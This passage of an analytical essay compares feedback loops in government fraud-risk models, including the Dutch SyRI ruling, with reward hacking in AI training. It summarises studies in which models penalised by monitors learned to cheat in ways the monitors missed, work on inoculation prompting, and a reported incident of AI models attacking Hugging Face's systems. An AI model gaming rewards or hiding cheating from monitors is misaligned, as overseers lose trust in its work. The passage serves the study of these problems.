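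The paper shows that setting $\delta$ to twice the strength of the response, here 3, is always enough to make retraining converge. Each new forecast is then a quarter of what it would have been, and the forecasts settle at 4 minutes. At that forecast, however, people watch for 16 minutes, four times as long as predicted. This error could be acceptable for a platform that only ranks videos, if promotion affects all of them equally, but not for an employment office that tells people their risk.

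An agency could penalise a new model for moving away from an older one, instead of penalising weights for moving away from zero. This would also steady retraining, but it would preserve any prejudice in the older model. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) adds that in models with many inputs, regularisation may increase reliance on misleading features, especially when the model's own influence reinforces them. Neither kind of penalty improves the measure itself, so a chatbot kept close to its reference model is still optimised for a flawed reward, and a stable risk score can still be based on bad labels.

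*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines the two ideas. It considers an agent whose environment changes in response to its policy, and shows that repeated re-optimisation converges to a stable policy if the penalty is strong enough. Developers can also periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, doing this $k$ times has the same effect as making the penalty $k$ times weaker. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), however, replacing the reference gave a significantly higher true reward than a single stage of training, so the path training takes seems to matter as well as the final objective.

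### Training against cheating that developers have seen

A developer who finds an agent cheating can penalise the behaviour. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a small Qwen model, with ten training runs for each set-up. In a programming task with a loophole, they applied a simple penalty whenever a monitor flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

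A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked. Simulated monitors that were right only 70 percent of the time, with random errors, did at least as well as real monitors with equal or better accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for training to exploit. With more careful designs, Wong and colleagues sometimes reduced cheating on two other tasks to its level before training. They also found that including easier problems reduced hacking, whereas Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first tended to make it start earlier. Both findings may be right, since one concerns the mix of problems and the other concerns their order.

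A penalty on visible signs of cheating favours hidden cheating as well as honest work. A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring partly because training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* relays Anthropic's disclosure that it had accidentally exposed about 8 percent of its models' reasoning to the reward. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time.

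In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and left it out when they used the model. The idea is that a model which cheats on request has less reason to learn to cheat when no one asks. In one experiment, they trained a model only on programs that passed a visible test without solving the problem, using prompts that asked for such programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because it still learned how to write proper code and follow instructions.

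The method is sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, changing the first word of the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The method worked very well in *Countdown-Code*, where Khalifa and colleagues found that two Qwen models cheated almost every time in training but hardly ever after the researchers removed the training instruction.

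The behaviour can come back, though. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction could trigger bad behaviour, even if they meant the opposite. Training on a model's own answers made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a newly trained symbol that users can't type. In their main tests, models trained with an earlier version of the method gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time when given the English instruction, compared with at most 8 percent for models trained with the new version. The new version also worked on reward hacking but failed on flattery and harassment. They conclude that it hides the behaviour without removing it.

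Developers already use inoculation alongside other measures. Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend it to limit the damage from hacking that environment tests and transcript monitoring miss. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a different use of known cases of hacking, in which the model reviews its faulty reasoning, rewrites that step and continues with the real task. The developers then train on the corrected versions. They also screen tasks for loopholes and audit the model throughout training.

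A risk score raises no comparable worry about concealment, because a formula calculates it from a claim's characteristics, and auditors with access to the formula can recalculate the score for any group. A correction can still move the fault elsewhere. In Amsterdam, the corrected model wrongly flagged different groups, but the city found this out by counting wrong flags.

But the people being scored may adapt. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms so that a hospital's model will recommend extra care. Similarly, fraudsters who learn which answers trigger a check can change their answers. The remaining fraud then looks more like an honest claim, much as penalising visible signs of cheating in an AI agent can leave the less visible kind. Agencies try to prevent this by keeping their models secret, as DWP does, but secrecy also makes it harder for honest people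 to challenge a mistake.

### Appeals, suspensions and courts

A Dutch court dealt with that conflict in 2020. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Seven parties challenged it, and Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, submitted a critical brief (ESCR-Net, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*; ASIL). On 5 February, The Hague District Court held that the law governing SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

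The court weighed the government's interest in using SyRI against the intrusion on privacy and found that the interest did not justify the intrusion. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* lists the objections as a lack of transparency and control, and a substantial risk of discrimination against people in the poor neighbourhoods where the government used SyRI. ESCR-Net reports that the government had to stop using the system.

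The ruling did not depend on proof of a feedback loop. That is an advantage of legal remedies, because outsiders can rarely get the successive training files needed to prove that a loop exists. A court can ask whether a government has justified its use of a system even if nobody can say exactly how the system goes wrong.

Appeals work on individual cases, but they can also repair data. If a claimant overturns a refusal and the agency corrects its records, the next model learns from the right label. But people appeal only against decisions that hurt them, and only if they know about the decision and can manage the process. Appeals therefore don't correct cases where an office missed fraud, and they probably correct wrongful decisions more often for people with time and legal help.

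For an agent in training, the closest equivalent to an appeal is regrading, in which a reviewer overturns a reward that the agent shouldn't have received and the developer corrects the training data. A simulation has no people in it to complain, so the developer has to look for wrongly given rewards. Once an agent acts in the world, it can harm people who never agreed to deal with it, such as the staff of Hugging Face after OpenAI's models attacked the site's systems. Those people would need a way to find out which agent was responsible and to reach someone with the power to stop it.

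Suspension is technically easy, since a developer can withdraw a model or return to an earlier version. Deciding who can order it is harder. Anthropic's training error went unnoticed for a long time, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer, whose own checks may miss the problem. An outside body with access to training records could have the role that the court had in the SyRI case.

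A suspension also has to cover the data a system leaves behind. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins carried over to new versions because OpenAI trained them on answers from older ones. If a later Dutch fraud model learned from investigations that SyRI had prompted, it could repeat SyRI's selections even after the court had ended SyRI's use.
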